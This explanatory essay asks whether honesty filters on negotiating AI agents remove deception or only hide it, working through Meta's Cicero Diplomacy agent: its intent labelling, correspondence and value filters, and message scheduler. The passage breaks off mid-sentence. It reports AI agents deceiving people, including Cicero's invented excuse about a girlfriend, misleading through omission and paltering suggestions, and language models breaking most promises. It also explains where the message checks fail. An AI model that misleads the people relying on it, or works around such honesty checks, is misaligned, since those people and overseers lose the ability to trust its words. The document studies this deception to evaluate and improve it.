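# Whether honesty filters on negotiating AI agents remove deception or hide it

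## Diplomacy, deception and the two possible effects of a filter

An AI agent that negotiates sends messages to other parties and then takes actions. Developers who want honest messages can add an honesty filter, a check that blocks candidate messages it judges false or at odds with the agent's plan. They can also train the agent against a lie detector, a classifier that scores a model's output or internal activations for deception. Both methods target what the agent says, and they may or may not change what it plans to do to the people who rely on its messages.

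Suppose an agent plays France in the board game Diplomacy and is allied with England. It calculates that its best move this turn is to send its fleet from Brest into the English Channel, against its ally. England asks whether the fleet is coming. The agent's language model drafts a denial, but the filter blocks the message because it contradicts the planned move. The agent then sends something vaguer, or nothing at all. England has heard no lie, but the order to the fleet still stands, and if England has left the Channel open, the attack succeeds just as it would have after a denial. The filter has then hidden the deception. It would have removed the deception if the agent, unable to deny the attack, had dropped it as no longer worthwhile.

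### The rules that matter

Diplomacy has seven players, who control Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey on a map of Europe before the First World War. Of the map's 75 regions, 34 are supply centres, which count towards victory and determine how many armies and fleets a player can keep. A player who owns 18 supply centres wins outright. Under the quick-start rules from the game's publisher, Renegade Game Studios, players count their supply centres at the end of a Fall turn, and the game can also end in a draw, after a fixed number of turns or at a time limit.

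Each turn begins with players negotiating in private, usually in pairs. They "may say anything they wish, and nothing said is binding", as the game's inventor puts it in The Diplomatic Pouch's *Introduction to Diplomacy*. All players then submit their orders at the same time, so nobody can check a promise before acting on it. An order tells a unit to hold its place, to move to a neighbouring region, to support another unit, or, for a fleet, to carry an army across water.

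Support makes trust valuable. When two units with equal support contest a region, the usual result is a standoff in which neither moves. To advance, a player therefore needs more units behind the attack than the defender has, and another player can supply the extra unit. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues note in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that players often cannot make effective progress alone for this reason. Trusting a neighbour also frees units that would otherwise guard the shared border. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) concludes that long-term trust can be critical to success because private agreements are not binding.

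The same unguarded border makes betrayal attractive, and only one player can win outright. Scoring rules can increase the temptation. Leagues often stop a game at a fixed date and divide the points. Under the sum-of-squares rule, a player with *c* supply centres receives *c*² divided by the sum of the squares of all players' centre counts. If a game stops with the centres split 12, 8, 7, 4 and 3, and two players eliminated, the leader scores 144/282, or 51%, and the player with 8 centres scores 23%. If the leader seizes one centre from that player on the final turn, the shares become 58% and 17%, and the victim has no turn left to retaliate. Earlier in the game the victim can strike back or warn others, so the timing of a betrayal matters a good deal. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) write in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* that a betrayer often prepares the attack on the board while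 obscuring the goal with carefully composed messages, which need not contain an outright lie.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which presents a system for running any language model in full games of Diplomacy, reports that models broke between 60% and 78% of their promises to support or to attack. They kept promises to defend or stay neutral more often. They turned most readily on immediate neighbours, who are natural allies early on and competitors later. These rates do not measure how many of the promises were insincere when the models made them.

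### Cicero

The main case for studying the effect of filters is Cicero, the Diplomacy agent that Meta published in 2022. It combines a language model with a planning module, uses the planned moves to guide each message, and filters the messages before sending them. Bakhtin and colleagues entered it in 40 anonymous games of an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. The organisers told the human players only afterwards that an AI had taken part. Cicero's mean score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents; an even split among seven players would give each about 14.3%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Dishonesty is common in Diplomacy, but Cicero's developers claim that they reached this level by controlling its dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful" to its speaking partners. Critics have since disputed that description,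 citing particular betrayals. Even if the description is accurate, it applies to Cicero's dialogue, whereas the score measures the success of its moves. An agent could do well on both while taking territory from players who had misread its plans.

### Four ways to mislead an ally

A **lie** is a statement the speaker takes to be false, made so that the listener will believe it. France lies if it tells England "My fleet stays in Brest this turn" after ordering the fleet into the Channel. This is close to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), under which a lie need not be false or succeed in deceiving anyone. The entry's example is a prisoner in a story by Sartre who invents a hiding place for his comrade, not knowing that the comrade is there. The prisoner has lied, even though his statement was true and his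 captors learned the truth from it. A check for lies must therefore compare a message with what the agent takes to be true when it writes, such as its current plan, and not just with what happens later.

That comparison is at least possible with Cicero, because the program holds an explicit set of planned moves. Other language-model agents may have no such record, and some reason their way into a convenient belief before stating it. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents that must choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, acknowledges that this motivated reasoning makes it debatable whether the agent knew its statement was false. The resulting action has just as large an effect whether or not the agent knew.

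Some philosophers say a statement is a lie only if the speaker also believes they are vouching for its truth. On that view, a bluff in a negotiation may not be a lie, and Diplomacy has many borderline cases because its rules make every promise non-binding. The choice of definition matters for blame, but much less for England's player, who loses the Channel under either one.

A **broken commitment** is a move promised in a message and not played, whatever the speaker intended when promising. For example, France breaks a commitment if it says "I will support your army into Belgium" and its unit does something else. Wongkamjan and colleagues test for this by checking whether the action a player commits to in a message is among the orders that player finally submits. Agreeing to another player's proposal counts as committing to it. The test is practical because it doesn't require knowing what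 a player intended, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish a liar from a player who changed course. In one of their examples, Germany agrees to move to Sweden, then goes to Denmark to defend against France and does not tell England. They still class this as deception because England may act on the outdated agreement, but Germany did not lie if it meant to move to Sweden when it agreed. A player can also lie without breaking a commitment, as when France falsely claims that Russia made a threat.

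In a **strategic omission**, the speaker withholds something relevant because the listener would act on it in a way that hurts the speaker. For example, England tells France that it feels safe from France and is sending its fleets north. France replies, "Good luck in Norway." The reply contains no false statement. Under the traditional definition of lying, withholding a statement is not a lie unless silence is an agreed signal. Fallis argues in *Lying and omissions* that deceptive omissions can still be as common, misleading and dangerous as outright lies.

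**Paltering** means misleading someone with true statements. For example, France truthfully writes to England, "Both my armies are marching on Germany." England concludes that France is busy elsewhere and does not ask about the fleet. The deception judge in *Trilemma*, a language model that reads the agents' conduct, counts paltering as deception because its definition includes false beliefs that an agent causes without stating them. In a typical case, an agent gives a true but secondary reason instead of its real one.

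### Deceiving by commission and by omission

A speaker who lies or palters does something to bring about the belief, unlike one who deceives by omission. Chisholm and Feehan (1977) built their account of deception in *The intent to deceive* on this difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person deceives by commission when they cause a change in someone's beliefs or cause a false belief to persist, and by omission when they allow either to happen. Chisholm and Feehan also distinguished positive deception, which leaves the victim with a false belief, from negative deception, which leaves the victim without a true one. Together, these distinctions give eight cases, all of which can arise between France and England.

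| What happens to England's beliefs | By commission: France causes it | By omission: France allows it |
|---|---|---|
| England acquires a false belief | France writes that its fleet will stay in Brest | Germany wrongly vouches for France, England repeats this to France, and France lets it pass |
| England keeps a false belief | England begins to have doubts and France reassures it | England explains that it trusts France and will leave the Channel open, and France does not correct it |
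| England loses a true belief | France distracts England with other business until it forgets a warning | England forgets the warning unaided and France does not remind it |
| England never gains a true belief | France persuades Germany, which knows of the attack, to keep quiet | France does not mention the attack |

A filter that blocks false statements covers only part of the middle column. It stops the message about the fleet in Brest, and it stops the reassurance if giving it requires a false statement. It does not stop paltering, and it has nothing to check when France sends no message.

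Some critics deny that the lower half of the table is deception, because keeping someone ignorant differs from leading them into error. Chisholm and Feehan acknowledged that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception. If the critics are right, an agent that keeps its attack plans to itself is only being secretive, as every Diplomacy player must be about something. But the objection is weaker for attacks on allies. An ally who leaves a border open usually does so because they believe the neighbour will stay away. An agent that plans to attack, sees this false belief and lets it stand belongs in the second row of the table, where the victim is in error as well as ignorant.

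Whether a silence deceives therefore depends on what the listener already believes and what the speaker could have said. A filter that examines one message at a time has little of that information. *The Many Faces of Deception* (Sakama and Caminada, 2010) translates Chisholm and Feehan's cases into a formal logic of action and belief, and also treats deception as a matter of causation.

### The message and the strategy behind it

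The agent's underlying strategy is how it chooses its actions and whom it exploits, as distinct from how it words its messages. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) separates the two in a much simpler setting than Diplomacy. Language-model agents publicly announce an action in a game with known payoffs, then privately choose what to do. Because the payoffs are known, the researchers can list every combination of announcements, find each opportunity to break a promise, and work out who gains when an agent does so. An overall lying rate would not show who gains, because two agents may break their word equally often while only one of them does it at the others' expense.

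A filter on messages could still change the agent's strategy. If France must stay silent where it would once have reassured England, England may grow suspicious and defend the Channel, and the attack would lose its value. But France will abandon the plan in advance only if the part of the agent that selects moves takes into account what the agent will be able to say. If the agent plans first and the filter's results never feed back into planning, the plan stays the same.

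The two hypotheses about filters agree on the easiest thing to measure and diverge on the rest.

| Observation after adding the filter | If it removes deception | If it hides deception |
|---|---|---|
| False statements by the agent | Fewer | Fewer |
| Partners' false beliefs about what the agent will do | Rarer | About as common |
| Partners' losses from relying on the agent | Smaller | About the same |
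| Situations that nobody tested | The improvement carries over | No reason to expect an improvement |

A fall in the number of lies therefore doesn't favour either hypothesis. Distinguishing them requires evidence of what partners believed and what they lost. A loss counts as exploitation when the victim left themselves open to attack because they had misjudged the agent's intentions. If they saw the attack coming, it is ordinary play. The last row of the table matters because an agent may behave well only where its developers looked. For example, it might stop denying planned attacks on its neighbours but still mislead a third player about an alliance, because the filter compares messages only with the agent's own next move.

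A filter could also remove deception from one relationship and hide it in another. An agent barred from answering falsely could lose its chance to attack a wary ally who asks direct questions, while a trusting ally who asks nothing would remain as exposed as before. An average over all partners could then show a modest improvement even if the players who trusted the agent most gained nothing.

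## How Cicero ties its messages to its plans

Cicero chooses its moves before it writes messages about them. Meta's announcement of the agent, *CICERO* (2022), describes four steps. Cicero predicts what every player will do, given the board and the conversations so far. It refines those predictions by planning and forms an **intent**, the set of moves planned for itself and for the player it is about to address. A language model then drafts several candidate messages from the intent, and filters reject some of them. If the planner decides to send France's fleet from Brest into the English Channel, the language model receives that order as part of its input when it writes to England.

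Cicero's language model does not influence the plan. Noam Brown, one of Cicero's developers, explains in Popular Science's *Meta's new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* that the team wanted to take as much strategy as possible away from the language model because such models have known shortcomings. Humans who lie in Diplomacy usually do so to serve a scheme, but the part of Cicero that writes messages has no scheme, so a draft that contradicts the plan is likely due to a writing error or a habit copied from the human players whose messages it learned from.

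### The planned move

The planner starts from a model of human play, which predicts the orders a player would give on this board after these conversations. Its planning algorithm, piKL, then assumes that each player wants a high score but will not stray far from the prediction. Formally, each player maximises

expected score − *λ* × (distance from predicted human play)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The larger *λ* is, the more piKL's predictions of players' actions follow what their conversations suggest rather than what would benefit them most.

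Cicero picks its own orders by a similar rule with a very small *λ*. Bakhtin and colleagues have it choose the orders *a* that maximise

*u*(*a*) + 0.003 × ln *τ*(*a*)

where *u*(*a*) is Cicero's expected share of the final score and *τ*(*a*) is the probability that a human in its position would play *a* after the same conversations. What Cicero has said thus exerts some pull on what it does, but a weak one. Suppose France's talks with England make keeping the fleet in Brest ten times as probable as attacking. The second term then favours Brest by 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.007. Cicero will still attack if that raises its expected score by more than 0.7 percentage points. Taking one centre from an ally on the last turn can be worth ten times as much under sum-of-squares scoring.

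The estimates of *u* come from self-play, in which copies of the agent play each other many times. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) explains that this training contained no natural-language dialogue. It reflected negotiation only indirectly, because the team kept the agents' moves close to those of human players who had negotiated. The planner therefore learned the value of an attack from games without messages or a filter, and could not learn from them that an attack is worth less when Cicero cannot deny it.

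The planner returns a range of likely moves for each of the other players but only one for Cicero. Brown and colleagues did this to avoid inconsistency between dialogue and behaviour. Cicero chooses the partner's half of the intent differently. It considers moves that the partner is reasonably likely to make and that a human would plausibly discuss at that point, then takes the one with the highest expected value for itself. If Cicero is playing France and writing to Germany, the German move in the intent is closer to a request than a forecast. The intent also covers the next few phases, through the next movement turn, but a model of human play fills in the orders for those phases without planning.

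### Writing from an intent

The dialogue model has 2.7 billion parameters. After it had first been trained on internet text, the team trained it further on about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on webDiplomacy.net. Each of these examples paired a message with the board, the earlier conversation and an intent, so the model learned which messages go with which plans. During a game, the planner supplies the intent.

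Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the effect by giving the model different intents for England in the same position. When the plan was to convoy an army to Belgium, the model sent Germany a request to support the convoy. When the plan was to convoy to Norway and move aggressively into the Barents Sea against Russia, it sent Germany a message describing both moves, but sent Russia only a question about whether it minded an army in Norway.

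Two Diplomacy experts from the research team also rated messages in 126 situations, without knowing which version of the model had written each one. They judged 93% of messages (117) consistent with the agent's plan when the model had the intent, 83% (105) when it had the board but no intent, and 76% (96) when it had only the conversation. The test is easy to pass by accident, as the 83% shows, because a message that never mentions the plan can hardly contradict it. Even so, supplying the intent cut the inconsistent messages from 21 to 9, before any filtering.

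The control is probably weakest when Cicero plans to attack the player it is messaging, which is also when honesty matters most. Human players seldom warn the victim of an attack, so the training data contain few honest messages paired with hostile plans. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that hostile intents sometimes fell outside the dialogue model's training distribution. In those cases, the model is more likely to ignore the planned attack when it writes a message.

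### Labelling human messages with intents

The game archive records messages and moves, but not what players planned when they wrote. The moves they went on to make are an unreliable substitute. Suppose a human playing France wrote "My fleet stays in Brest this turn" and then sailed into the Channel. Labelling the message with that move would teach the dialogue model to deny a planned attack on the Channel. Cicero's planner could then pass on its true plan and the dialogue model would produce a lie. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion who worked on the project, says in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that the language model had to overcome "the density of human lying in the training data". Actual moves are also misleading labels for honest messages if later conversation changed the sender's mind.

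The team instead trained a second model to infer a plan from each message. They defined a message's intent as the moves that its sender and recipient would most probably make if nobody said anything more. Under this definition, the label for France's lie should be a fleet that stays in Brest, because that is what France claimed it would do. The dialogue model will then associate the lie with the plan that would have made it true, so it can learn from the sentence without learning to lie.

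For this to work, the labelling model must take messages at their word. A model trained on all the games would learn that players sometimes do the opposite of what they say, and would label some messages accordingly. Brown and colleagues therefore trained it on a "truthful" subset, which they selected with a **lie score**. They took a dialogue model trained without intents and gave it a turn's conversation and the moves that followed. They then computed how probable it was that someone would open the next turn with a reproach, such as "you lied to me last turn". The score was

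*L* = max over *i*, *j* of Σ *P*(player *i* sends reproach *m* to player *j*)

where the sum runs over a list of reproaches. If the reproaches from England to France add up to 0.03 and no other pair of players has a higher total, the turn scores 0.03. The team removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

The 5% is a cutoff, not an estimate of how often people lied. The remaining turns will include lies that the victim never discovered or did not complain about. Some turns will also score high because a player promised sincerely and then changed course, since the victim may feel just as deceived. This second error does little harm to the labelling, because a player who breaks a promise has sent messages that don't match their moves, whether or not they lied.

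*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes Cicero itself as trained on the truthful subset, though the restriction applied specifically to the model that labelled the messages. The dialogue model learned from the wider archive, including messages from players who lied, with labels that should match what each message claimed.

The labelling model also had to treat each message as final, so the team cut off the conversation after the message and added two invented ones, in which each player told the other, "I've entered those orders." These signalled that both players had accepted whatever the real message proposed. The model would then label a request such as "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" as an army moving from Munich to Burgundy, even if the human recipient had refused.

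To test the labels, team members manually recorded the orders described in 194 messages. They then counted how often the model's predicted moves contained those orders.

| Version of the labelling model | Predictions containing the hand-labelled orders |
|---|---|
| Simpler baseline | 77% |
| Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue | 87% |
| With injected agreement messages as well | 93% |
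| With the truthful subset as well | 97% |

The truthful subset added four points, or about eight messages out of 194, on top of a larger gain from the other two changes. The 97% measures how well the labels on human messages matched their content, and so how clean the dialogue model's training data was. It doesn't measure Cicero's honesty. The expert ratings and the tests of the next filter are better evidence of how often Cicero's own messages matched its plans.

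### The correspondence filter

Since the dialogue model sometimes strays from its intent, Cicero checks each draft with a **correspondence filter**. This uses a model that predicts a player's orders from the board and the conversation. The filter computes the probability of Cicero's planned orders for the current turn twice, once with the conversation as it stands and once as if Cicero had sent the draft. It blocks the draft if

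*P*(planned orders, after the draft) − *P*(planned orders, before the draft) < −0.005

Suppose the model gives France's planned orders, including the move into the Channel, a probability of 0.20. The draft "My fleet stays in Brest this turn" lowers this to 0.02, so the filter blocks it. "Good luck in Norway" lowers it only to 0.198 and passes. The filter can work without checking whether a sentence is true, as long as the model's predictions respond to statements about moves. Such predictions can change sharply after a single message. In an example from Brown and colleagues, a model gave England a 94% chance of convoying an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to convoy to Belgium instead, though England had never agreed to this, and the model gave Belgium a probability of 85%.

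A fixed threshold can miss lies, at least if the filter compares plain probabilities, as the team's description implies. When the planned orders start with a probability of 0.004, no message can lower it by 0.005, so even a flat denial gets through. This need not be rare. The orders cover all of a player's units at once, so any exact combination may be improbable, and nothing in the conversation points to a surprise attack on a trusted ally.

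The team set the threshold using 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of Cicero played against humans. Annotators had found a mismatch between message and intent in 20 of them. At the chosen setting, the filter caught 65% of the mismatches (about 13) and blocked 24% of the other messages (about 238).

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message contradicted the intent | 13 | 7 | 20 |
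| Message did not | 238 | 755 | 993 |
| Total | 251 | 762 | 1,013 |

About one blocked message in twenty was a real contradiction. Among the messages that passed, the share of contradictions fell from 2.0% to 0.9%, so the filter removed a little over half of a problem that was already uncommon. (Bakhtin and colleagues give the 24% as a share of all messages, which would make almost no difference to these counts.)

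The 65% is an imprecise estimate because it is based on only 20 mismatches, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%. The team also chose the threshold using these same messages, which tends to make a result look better than it is. If the 0.9% held for the 5,277 messages Cicero sent in its 40 league games, about 48 of them would have contradicted its plan, slightly more than one per game. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it occasionally sent such messages.

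In the live games, the filter blocked 18.78% of the messages it was applied to, according to Brown and colleagues. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed messages from five games between copies of Cicero concluded that most of the blocked ones were not clear inconsistencies, so the block rate does not measure how often Cicero tried to lie. The expert described what the filter removed as bad dialogue or "generic waffle", and thought that removing it improved the conversation.

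The same review found no blocked inconsistency that would have benefited Cicero. Five self-play games are little evidence about play against people, whom a well-chosen lie might fool more easily. But the finding fits the design, because the planner is not designed to produce lies. The filter therefore mostly catches mistakes, and removing them takes away nothing the strategy depended on. In Popular Science, Brown describes a more ambitious role for the filters, saying they take out "the most extreme forms of deception". An early version of Cicero may well have needed that, but in the final agent the labels and the intent had probably prevented much of the deception before a draft reached the filter.

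### The nonsense filter

Another filter, which has little to do with honesty, rejected a larger share of drafts. The dialogue model often contradicted earlier messages, described moves that had never happened or proposed impossible ones. To catch these errors, the team trained 16 classifiers to tell genuine human messages from corrupted ones. Some corrupted messages named the wrong country or region. Others replied to a conversation from which the team had deleted recent messages, or came from a weaker language model that filled in missing words without seeing the board. Separate classifiers specialised in bad explanations, miscounted units and misplaced negatives such as "won't". Cicero discarded a draft if it scored above the threshold on any of the 16 classifiers.

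With the chosen settings, the filter caught 90% of the nonsense in a set of 1,448 messages that experts had marked as sensible or not, but it blocked 63% of all the messages. Since 348 of the messages were nonsense, roughly 600 of the 915 blocked must have been sensible. This was tolerable because Cicero could draft again, and it needed 2.7 drafts on average to get one through. On a separate set of 362 messages, the filter caught 83% of the nonsense. In live games, it blocked about 53% of drafts.

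A filter this strict could let through only bland messages like "ok", which contain nothing to get wrong. Brown and colleagues checked for this and found that the median message became 7.3% shorter, but only 1.7% shorter among messages of at least 30 characters.

The 16 classifiers partly overlap with the correspondence filter, because 12 of them receive the intent as an input and can detect a message that suits a different plan. The one trained on negated messages could catch "I won't move to the Channel" where the plan requires "I will". But the corrupted training examples imitate the mistakes of language models, and none came from players the team had identified as lying. A fluent falsehood on a subject outside the intent may look just like ordinary human text.

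Park and colleagues describe a game in which Cicero's infrastructure failed for ten minutes. When a human player asked afterwards where it had been, Cicero answered that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. They call this a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have increased the player's trust. The answer may not meet the definition of a lie, because nothing in Cicero's design gives the dialogue model a record of the failure to contradict, but it misled the player either way. It was unrelated to Cicero's planned orders, which gave the correspondence filter no grounds for blocking it. The team also used a cruder defence against invented personal details, a list of about 100 forbidden words and phrases such as "timezone" and "internet", but this reply got past it.

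### What the checks cover

Cicero's controls are strongest for one subject, its own orders for the current turn, and become weaker as a message moves away from it.

| What the message is about | What guides the wording | Does the correspondence filter test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero's orders this turn | The planner's chosen move | Yes |
| The partner's orders this turn | A plausible move that would suit Cicero | No |
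| Orders on later turns | A prediction of human play | No |
| A third player's plans or words | Conversation and board, but no intent | No |
| Cicero's life outside the game | Conversation only | No |

A contradiction the team published falls in the second row. Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army to Venice, and Italy agreed. Later, Cicero wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice". Italy, played by a member of the team, protested that Austria had suggested the move. The correspondence filter measures only whether a message makes Austria's own orders look less likely, and this reversal need not have done so. The nonsense filter is supposed to detect such reversals, but it missed this one. Meta uses the exchange to show that its filters are imperfect.

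The controls are also limited in time. Mike Lewis, another of Cicero's developers, says in a comment quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take", and adds that it sometimes changes its plans. *We Need to Talk About Cicero* objects that the developers' paper leaves it unclear how long Cicero's words and actions have to agree. The correspondence filter, at least, compares a draft only with the plan that exists just before sending, and does not recheck the message if Cicero replans afterwards.

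Cicero's filters check that a message matches its plan for the current turn when the message is sent, though they miss some mismatches. They do nothing to prevent broken commitments. When a draft fails the check, Cicero can write another from the same intent. A separate value filter can withhold a message that would give away an attack.

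## What Cicero leaves unsaid

Cicero's language model writes each message from the moves that the planner has chosen. This works well with an ally who needs to know those moves to support them, but a message to a player Cicero is about to attack could reveal which of their territories is the target. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and in the supplement to their paper they compare the problem to Rock-Paper-Scissors, where "one should not honestly reveal that one intends to play Rock".

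The team gave the language model Cicero's true plan even when it was hostile, because using a false plan in those cases would have made Cicero lie routinely. They then added a **value filter**, which blocks messages that Cicero predicts will lower its score. The filter estimates how the recipient will respond and how that response would affect Cicero's score. It never checks whether a message is true, so it is not an honesty filter.

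### How the value filter works

The filter compares several drafts of the same message:

1. The dialogue model drafts eight candidates from one intent.
2. For each candidate, Cicero adds the message to the conversation and uses its model of human play to predict what the two players would now do.
3. The planning algorithm, piKL, refines the prediction of the recipient's orders.
4. Cicero calculates how well its own planned moves would score against the recipient's predicted moves.
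5. If the eight scores differ enough, Cicero discards the three lowest candidates and picks one of the other five at random.

The value of a candidate message *m* is therefore

*V*(*m*) = Σ *P*(*b* | conversation, *m*) × *u*(*a*\*, *b*)

where *a*\* is Cicero's planned set of orders, *b* is a set of orders the recipient might give, and *u* is Cicero's expected share of the final score. The planned orders are the same for every candidate, so the filter looks for better words to accompany the plan and does not look for a better plan.

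The scores differ enough if the highest exceeds the lowest by at least 0.007 or is at least 1.1 times the lowest. For comparison, the average player scores 0.143. The second condition only matters when Cicero is doing badly, with a lowest score below 0.07, because otherwise a ratio of 1.1 already implies a gap of at least 0.007. Bakhtin and colleagues chose these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15% of the time. When the scores are closer together, their ranking may be mostly noise.

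This filter removes the worst candidate messages and leaves a random choice among the rest, because the team wanted to prevent the largest blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. That is more cautious than Meta AI's *Cicero AI negotiates, persuades and cooperates with people* suggests when it describes the filters as a way to "maximize value". If the filter acts 15% of the time and drops three candidates in eight when it does, it discards only about one candidate in eighteen overall.

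A message can change the score only by changing what Cicero predicts the recipient will do. The team imposed this restriction because some messages accompany good outcomes without causing them. In human games, for example, players usually thank each other after making an agreement, so a naive model could score thank-you messages as if they produced agreements. The planning step also reduces the apparent value of promises that are too good to be true and requests the recipient would be foolish to grant.

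The calculation leaves out trust, and this omission favours withholding information. Cicero evaluates dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not model how a message affects a relationship over the rest of the game. If a frank warning would lose Cicero a territory now but make its later promises more believable, the filter counts only the lost territory. It also does not penalise an evasive message for the resentment it will cause next turn.

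To test the filter, the team showed Diplomacy experts pairs of messages from 127 scenarios, one the filter had kept and one it had discarded. The experts preferred the kept message in 62% of the pairs where they had a preference, which is better than chance. The test does not measure how many of the discarded messages gave away an attack, because the filter can also discard ordinary strategic mistakes, such as suggesting a move that would hurt Cicero.

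### Which messages pass both filters

The value filter works alongside the correspondence filter, which blocks messages that make Cicero's planned orders look less likely. In an invented example of how the two interact, England has an army in Belgium and a fleet in the North Sea that could support it. Cicero, playing France, plans to attack Belgium with one army and support the attack with another. If the English fleet supports the army in Belgium, the two sides are equally strong and the attack fails. Otherwise, France takes Belgium. Suppose France's expected score is 0.24 if the attack succeeds and 0.20 if it fails, and that France's planned orders have a probability of 0.20 given the conversation so far.

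| Draft from France to England | Probability of France's planned orders after the draft | Chance that England supports Belgium | Value to France |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I won't touch Belgium this turn." | 0.02 | 20% | 0.232 |
| "I'm attacking Belgium this turn." | 0.90 | 90% | 0.204 |
| "Has Russia said anything to you about Sweden?" | 0.20 | 40% | 0.224 |
| "Your fleet could take Norway this turn." | 0.20 | 15% | 0.234 |

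If the correspondence filter catches the denial, it discards the message. The admission passes that filter easily, but the value filter discards it because it has by far the lowest value. The question about Sweden and the suggestion about Norway pass both filters, so England hears about Scandinavia but not Belgium.

This joint effect is an inference from the design, which Bakhtin and colleagues did not test by measuring it. They ran simulated games with filters switched off, but they compared scores and did not record what the other players believed.

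Bakhtin and colleagues' description of the two filters points to the same conflict. They explain that the correspondence filter reinforces the partner's impression that Cicero will do what it plans, and that the value filter influences the partner to act in ways that benefit Cicero. When Cicero plans to support England into Holland, one message can do both. When it plans to attack England, a message that signals the attack will usually harm Cicero, so the easiest way to satisfy both filters is to avoid the subject. Gwern, a writer quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, says more generally that honesty is "a system-level property, not a part-level property".

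The table also shows that the value filter alone would not prevent lying. The denial has a higher value than the question about Sweden because it makes England less likely to defend. Only the correspondence filter works against the denial, and it missed about a third of the contradictions in the team's test. The value filter will not stop a useful lie that the correspondence filter misses. Such lies are probably rare, since the planner does not request them.

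Withholding the admission may also make Cicero more likely to go through with the attack. Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message. If it had told England about the attack, its planner would have predicted that England would defend Belgium and might have chosen a different move. In this respect, the value filter protects the deception instead of removing it, because it blocks a message that could have led Cicero to drop the attack.

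### When Cicero admits an attack anyway

The value filter can still let through messages that announce an attack, because it only compares the drafts with each other. If five of the eight drafts announce the attack on Belgium, the filter can remove three of them, but two of the remaining five still announce it, so Cicero has a two-in-five chance of sending one. If all eight announce it in similar terms, their values may be too close for the filter to remove any.

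Andrew Goff, the Diplomacy champion who worked on Cicero, told Vice that Cicero learned not to volunteer information but "would usually give an honest answer" to a specific question. The filters may explain this. If England asks whether France is attacking Belgium, many of the natural replies are denials or admissions. The correspondence filter blocks most of the denials, and the value filter can drop only three of the drafts it compares, so an admission may still get through. Goff gave no figures for how often Cicero answered honestly.

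A separate rule makes brief evasions harder. Cicero blocks any message shorter than 20 characters if it is the first to that player in the turn or if the last one was also that short. The team added the rule because dull messages tended to lead to more dull messages. Cicero therefore cannot open a conversation with "We'll see" and must either answer the question or write something longer about another matter.

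### Suggestions chosen for their value to Cicero

The suggestion about Norway had the highest value in the example, and Cicero's design makes suggestions of this kind likely. Cicero fills the recipient's half of the intent with plausible orders that suit Cicero itself. Orders count as plausible if they satisfy both

*π*(*b*) ≥ 0.1 × max *π* and *h*(*b*) ≥ 0.1 × max *h*

where *π*(*b*) is the probability that the planner gives to the recipient's orders *b*, and *h*(*b*) is the probability that a human would discuss those orders next. In other words, each set of orders must be at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one on both measures. From the list of plausible orders, Cicero picks those with the highest *u*(*a*\*, *b*). If nothing satisfies both conditions, it uses the orders that a human would most probably discuss.

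Suppose the planner gives England a 40% chance of supporting Belgium and a 30% chance of sending its fleet to Norway, and people commonly discuss both moves. Both make the list. France scores 0.20 against the first and 0.24 against the second, so Cicero picks Norway. The dialogue model then receives an intent in which France attacks Belgium while England's fleet sails to Norway, and it may well write to England recommending Norway.

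Cicero's developers describe this part of the system more favourably. In a Reddit question-and-answer session, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, wrote that the agent makes plans for other players "that could benefit them" and bases its discussions on those plans. This is partly right, because the planner gives more probability to moves that are good for the recipient. But it evaluates those moves against a range of moves Cicero might make, before Cicero has settled on one. Moving to Norway looks good for England if France may leave Belgium alone, but worse if France is certain to attack. Cicero then makes its final choice among the listed orders based only on its own score.

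This selfishness does little harm when the two players are cooperating, since the partner often gains from the move that helps Cicero most. But when Cicero is planning an attack, the same procedure can find the move that leaves the victim most exposed. The correspondence filter does not prevent this, because it does not test what a message implies about the recipient's orders. The suggestion also need not contain anything false, since England's fleet really could take Norway. If England concludes from it that France is a helpful ally with no interest in Belgium, the suggestion has worked as paltering.

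The victim can also be a third player. Vice describes how Cicero might encourage France to attack Germany in order to draw German troops towards the French border before Cicero's own attack on Germany. France receives a fair proposal and may profit from it, while Germany is not part of the conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge a wider danger that conversational agents could learn to nudge people towards an objective, though they note that Cicero's intents can express only plans in a board game.

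### Deciding whether to write

Cicero can also conceal a plan by sending nothing. A separate model, the **message scheduler**, predicts whether Cicero should write to each of the other players. The team trained it to predict, after each event in a human conversation, how long the player waited before writing to each possible recipient. The training data marked the wait as infinite at the end of a turn's negotiation, so the scheduler also learned when people stop writing.

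The team had planned to use the predicted waiting times, but the game archive did not record when turns began and ended, and the model often scheduled messages too close to the deadline or after it. In play, Cicero therefore used the model only to decide whether to write. It sent each message after 15 seconds, or later if planning and drafting took longer.

The scheduler takes the board and the conversations so far as input, but not Cicero's intent. The team left out the intent because of technical limitations and to make simultaneous conversations easier to handle. They recognised that this could make Cicero too quiet when its plan required coordination. Imitating the average player would have made it quieter still, since the top 5% of players by rating sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player.

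Bakhtin and colleagues added two rules to correct this:

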